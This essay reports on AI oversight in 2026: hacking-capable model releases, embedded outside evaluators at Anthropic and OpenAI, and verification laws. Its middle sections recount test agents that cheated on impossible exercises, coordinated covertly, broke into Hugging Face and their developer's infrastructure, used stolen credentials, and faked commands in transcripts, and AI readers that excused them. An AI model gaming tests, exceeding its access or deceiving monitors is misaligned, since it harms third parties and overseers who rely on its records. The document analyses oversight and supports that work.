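The best argument for restricting a model is that defenders can use it first. Critics reply that the lead was short and the danger overstated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks, scoring 71.4% on AISI's hardest individual tasks against Mythos Preview's 68.6%, a difference that The Decoder describes as within the margin of error. Epoch AI reports sceptics' point that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. But a few weeks without a catastrophe are weak evidence, because attackers need time to learn a new tool and victims often discover a break-in late. AISI's results also make it hard to argue that the abilities were mostly marketing.

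Open-weight models set a firmer limit on restricted release. Their developers publish the model files, so anyone can run a copy and remove its safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that these models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from an earlier estimate of six to ten months. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. For Mythos Preview, that time would have run out between early August and early November 2026. If the gap stays the same, an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027.

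The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the model's files on 4 November, just under seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. One test does not prove that Kimi equals Mythos Preview, although the timing fits AISI's estimate. Moonshot's precaution is useful because restoring a missing skill is harder than removing a filter, but anyone with the files and suitable data can try to train the skill back in.

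A lead of four to seven months is useful only if defenders can repair their software that quickly. The November ledger lists 217 repairs, or 31 a month, and at that rate repairing the 4,866 outstanding flaws would take 13 years. At the faster rate implied by the later total of 629, it would still take more than four years. The pace should improve, because many of the reports are recent, and maintainers may repair the worst flaws first. Organisations that scan their own code can repair flaws much faster. CyberScoop reported in June that users of Claude Security, a tool built on one of Anthropic's publicly available models, had repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Restricting Mythos therefore probably helped large companies with security staff much more than it helped the volunteers whose software those companies use.

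The sanction that worked on Anthropic in June would not work on an open model. Moonshot is not an American company, and although the Commerce Department could order an American company to stop distributing a model's files, it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

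## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

The British tests of GPT-6.2 Astra could show what a nearly finished model was able to do, but not how OpenAI had trained it or what other models had done on the company's computers before anyone outside heard of them. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders examine those things too.

The promises followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who publicly warned as he left that AI could cause human extinction. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that former colleagues repeated the warning and that calls for the US government to step in grew louder. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, and that as a first step each should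 give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for its competitors.

The evaluators would get desks and badges. They could publish their main findings without editorial control by Anthropic and say what access they had not received. Anthropic already published risk reports and model descriptions running to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

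Within hours, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and xAI, expressed support. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) calls the access permanent, but only Anthropic's promise guaranteed it. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The law requires those banks to admit supervisors, so a bank cannot remove them when it dislikes their findings.

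### Six days at OpenAI

One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down was an incident that outsiders had already investigated. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

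METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was then urging AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to independent investigation, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. On 29 July, METR agreed with OpenAI to investigate this incident. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

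The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40% of the exercises are unintentionally impossible, and agents given those exercises looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store and discovered they could leave messages for one another there.

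About 1,200 agents used this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One of them assigned hundreds of tasks to others. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the rest, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own exercise. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find out how the exercises were graded. They had already worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed that a grader would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the calculated flags would have been accepted.

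METR's investigators reached these findings using a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, both supplied by OpenAI. Each transcript recorded what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the prototype, which OpenAI had switched off and encrypted.

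OpenAI also chose the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. They excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its plans for preventing a repeat, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The agents broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but this was also out of scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first activities leading to the breach to May.

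Three people could not have read all the transcripts, many of which were millions of words long. If the average was 1.5 million words, the collection had about two billion, and one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents and checked samples of the agents' work by hand. To find out how complete the collection was, they picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, though many of the transcripts had small gaps.

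At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, were false because an agent had made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the trick, but a careful fake would be harder to notice.

Working out what the agents did is an activity check, which METR could do well because the agents had left an enormous written record. The inquiry did not cover whether OpenAI's models are safe, which would require a property check.

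### What the inquiry depended on

METR takes no payment from the companies it investigates, but it accepts free use of their models. On this inquiry it used about $400,000 worth (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*), or about $22,000 per investigator per day. A foundation or a government could pay the bill instead, so this form of dependence would be fairly easy to end.

The evaluation would be harder to do without the company's model. METR's AI readers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR noticed no case in which a reader lied, but was not confident that it would have caught one. The readers tended to take the attackers' side, however. For example, one attacker used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description.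 The AI reader that summarised this did not make the deception clear. A second reader defended the attacker, arguing that other agents on the message board had approved the change.

A competitor's model might have judged the transcripts more strictly, but OpenAI would be very unlikely to send its models' private reasoning to Anthropic's computers. METR could have kept the data inside OpenAI by running an open-weight model on a machine there, though such models are some months behind the most advanced ones. Even running two unrelated models on a sample of the transcripts and comparing their summaries would have given some idea of how much the choice of model mattered.

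METR also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. In their drafts, they pointed out the gaps in this evidence, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but if it had refused, METR could only have published the smaller study with a warning about what was missing.

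OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, and METR changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft. METR writes that it disclosed any other important removals in the report. It also admits that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry influenced some drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Any evaluator who needs an invitation has the same worry, because a company that lets investigators in may get bad press for failures it could otherwise have kept hidden.

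### The terms since September

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. The six-person METR team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. These details come from a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

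OpenAI followed a month later, on 16 November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has the most ambitious task. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, including whether training rewards models for undermining human control and whether any model has tried to do so inside the company. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's.

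| | METR at OpenAI, July and August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people for six days | Six people, with no end date announced | Six people for four months |
| Access to records | Datasets that OpenAI supplied on request | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
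| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Conversations with staff | Nine researchers, at METR's request | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo may publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

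The last rule matters if an employee tells Apollo about something that has no written record. OpenAI could decline to confirm it, and Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined.

The other three pilots are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in only one training run, but it is the largest of its kind that OpenAI has done, and METR can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they work, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work, and mentions a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

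Altman had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different promise, the pledge AI companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In early December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Outside critics feared Apollo would be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

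The public learned about the narrowing less than three weeks after the announcement because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe its own limits. By comparison, the smallpox inspectors' reports can take a year or more to appear.

### A verdict without the evidence

METR published its first results from Anthropic on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from this assessment, a broader right than the redaction categories it had announced three weeks earlier would have given it. METR and Anthropic may have agreed on the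 terms of this assessment separately.

In the second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's judgement that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR disagreed about whether those models had crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning, and thought it plausible that they already had. This is some evidence that METR is willing to contradict its host on a point that mattered to Anthropic.

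METR now works rather like the information barriers used for warheads, in that six people see the secret evidence and the public sees only the verdict. The public cannot test METR on a known sample, as an arms inspector can test a barrier. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Most commercial secrets in AI lose their value within a year or two, so Anthropic could agree to release the redacted passages later. METR could publish hashes of them now, as Anthropic did with unpatched software flaws. Once the text was released, readers could judge METR's old verdicts against the evidence and decide how far to trust its new ones.

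### What the law lets outsiders demand

Evaluators who rely on an invitation can see only what the host agrees to show them. California has begun to build a firmer system of checks with SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies then verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

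This gives outsiders something definite to check. An official who couldn't write a good safety plan can still find out whether a company ran the tests it promised. But it also rewards vague promises, because a company that promises little has few commitments to break. The law caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

The state also needs people who can do the verifying. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and Stan gives 1 January 2028 as the deadline for the state to certify them. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. These audits check whether a company has the internal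 controls and procedures that state law requires. OpenAI supported both bills. A software industry association opposed them, arguing that national and international standards were still developing.

Certification could exclude unqualified or compromised verifiers if the state can recognise them. But the last deadline is more than two years away, and open-weight models will probably match the best closed models of December 2026 well before then.

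The European Union appointed a panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026, Stan reports. Under the EU's AI Act, the panel can formally alert the European Commission's AI Office to a model that it suspects of posing a serious risk. The Commission can then demand documents, or access to the model so that experts can test it, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. This allows an institution with no special knowledge of AI to act on the panel's judgement. However, the panel has to hear of a problem before it can raise an alert, and it is not stationed inside the companies.

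The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, doesn't need to understand how AI works to make companies hand over information. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives too. A lawyer with no technical training can compare what a company told its customers with what its employees wrote to each other, and a witness who lies under oath commits a crime. People who receive a subpoena also have much less choice about what to disclose than OpenAI's employees had when speaking to METR.

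Subpoenas also have limits. They produce documents a company already has, so they reveal little about dangers that nobody there looked for. The FTC investigates unfair and deceptive practices, and a company that openly describes its model as dangerous may not have deceived anyone. The FTC is also part of a government that has been in dispute with Anthropic over other matters, so it could use a subpoena to punish the company as well as to investigate it.

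Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for the industry. Such a body could require the same access from every member, so that no member would gain an advantage by keeping evaluators out. It could also charge all the companies a fee and use the money to pay the evaluators, so that they wouldn't need free credits from the company they are investigating. But if the companies control the body, they can weaken the standards together, and if membership is voluntary, the company that most needs checking can leave.

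In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei also proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. If evaluators had access by law, a company could no longer withdraw it after a critical report.

### Friends, rivals and former colleagues

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

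The point about authority is correct, and only a law can resolve it. The number of staff matters less than it seems as long as evaluators can have AI do most of the reading, although they then depend on the AI. The social ties are a real weakness. METR discloses them and has published a disagreement with Anthropic, but friends who disagree about a threshold can still share assumptions that neither would think to question.

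It would be difficult to find people who know enough and have no such ties, because the field is small. Since finishing work on the report that Ziosi co-wrote, one of its 13 writers has moved to Anthropic and one of its five advisers to OpenAI. Another writer works for Transluce, which is assessing OpenAI, and another has joined the California office that companies report serious incidents to. If the consultants of 1946 were even partly right about who can police a technology, the best evaluators will often be former colleagues of the people they evaluate.

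Accountants deal with this partly by requiring people to wait before auditing a former employer, and OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods. Another remedy is to use evaluators with opposing interests. Hugging Face has good reason to look hard for rogue agents. A team with engineers from a competing AI company would look even harder, but its host would have to redact even more. The two smallpox laboratories let each other's staff observe inspections, which is easier because they aren't commercial competitors.

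### What access can prove

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a different doubt in its title. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites a similar view from Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

Rare misbehaviour shows why. Suppose that a model tries to undermine its developer in one out of every 100,000 sessions inside the company. Evaluators who examine 10,000 random sessions, and recognise every attempt they see, have a chance of finding at least one of

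1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 10%.

Evaluators would need to read about 300,000 randomly chosen sessions for a 95% chance of finding an attempt. A report that "we had full access and found nothing" could therefore mean very little. Evaluators can do better by searching for suspicious sessions, but they then need to know what an attempt would look like.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a company state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. With a claim such as "no model has tried to disable its monitoring", evaluators can at least work out how much evidence would be enough. Somebody still has to choose the right claims, and experts often disagree about which safety work is worth doing. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Under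 the published terms, evaluators can report what they find but do not appear to have the power to delay a training run or a release.

Testing methods may also be falling behind. Recent models often recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) treats this as a reason to let evaluators work inside AI companies, where they can study training records and what models do in ordinary work. Apollo argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. No pre-release test would have covered the main model involved, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

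Records from inside the company are useful only as long as they are accurate. The agents in the July attack took great trouble to fake the commands in their transcripts, but they apparently made no attempt to disguise their reasoning and wrote openly about their plans to cheat. METR is not sure why. One of its guesses is that OpenAI tries to avoid rewarding or punishing models for what they write while reasoning, so they may never have learned to hide it. The company has since begun to monitor this reasoning more closely, and one of Apollo's four questions is whether it would reveal a model that was working against its developers. If later models learn to keep such plans out of what they write, transcripts will show fewer signs of cheating, and evaluators will lose the kind of evidence that METR relied on most in August.
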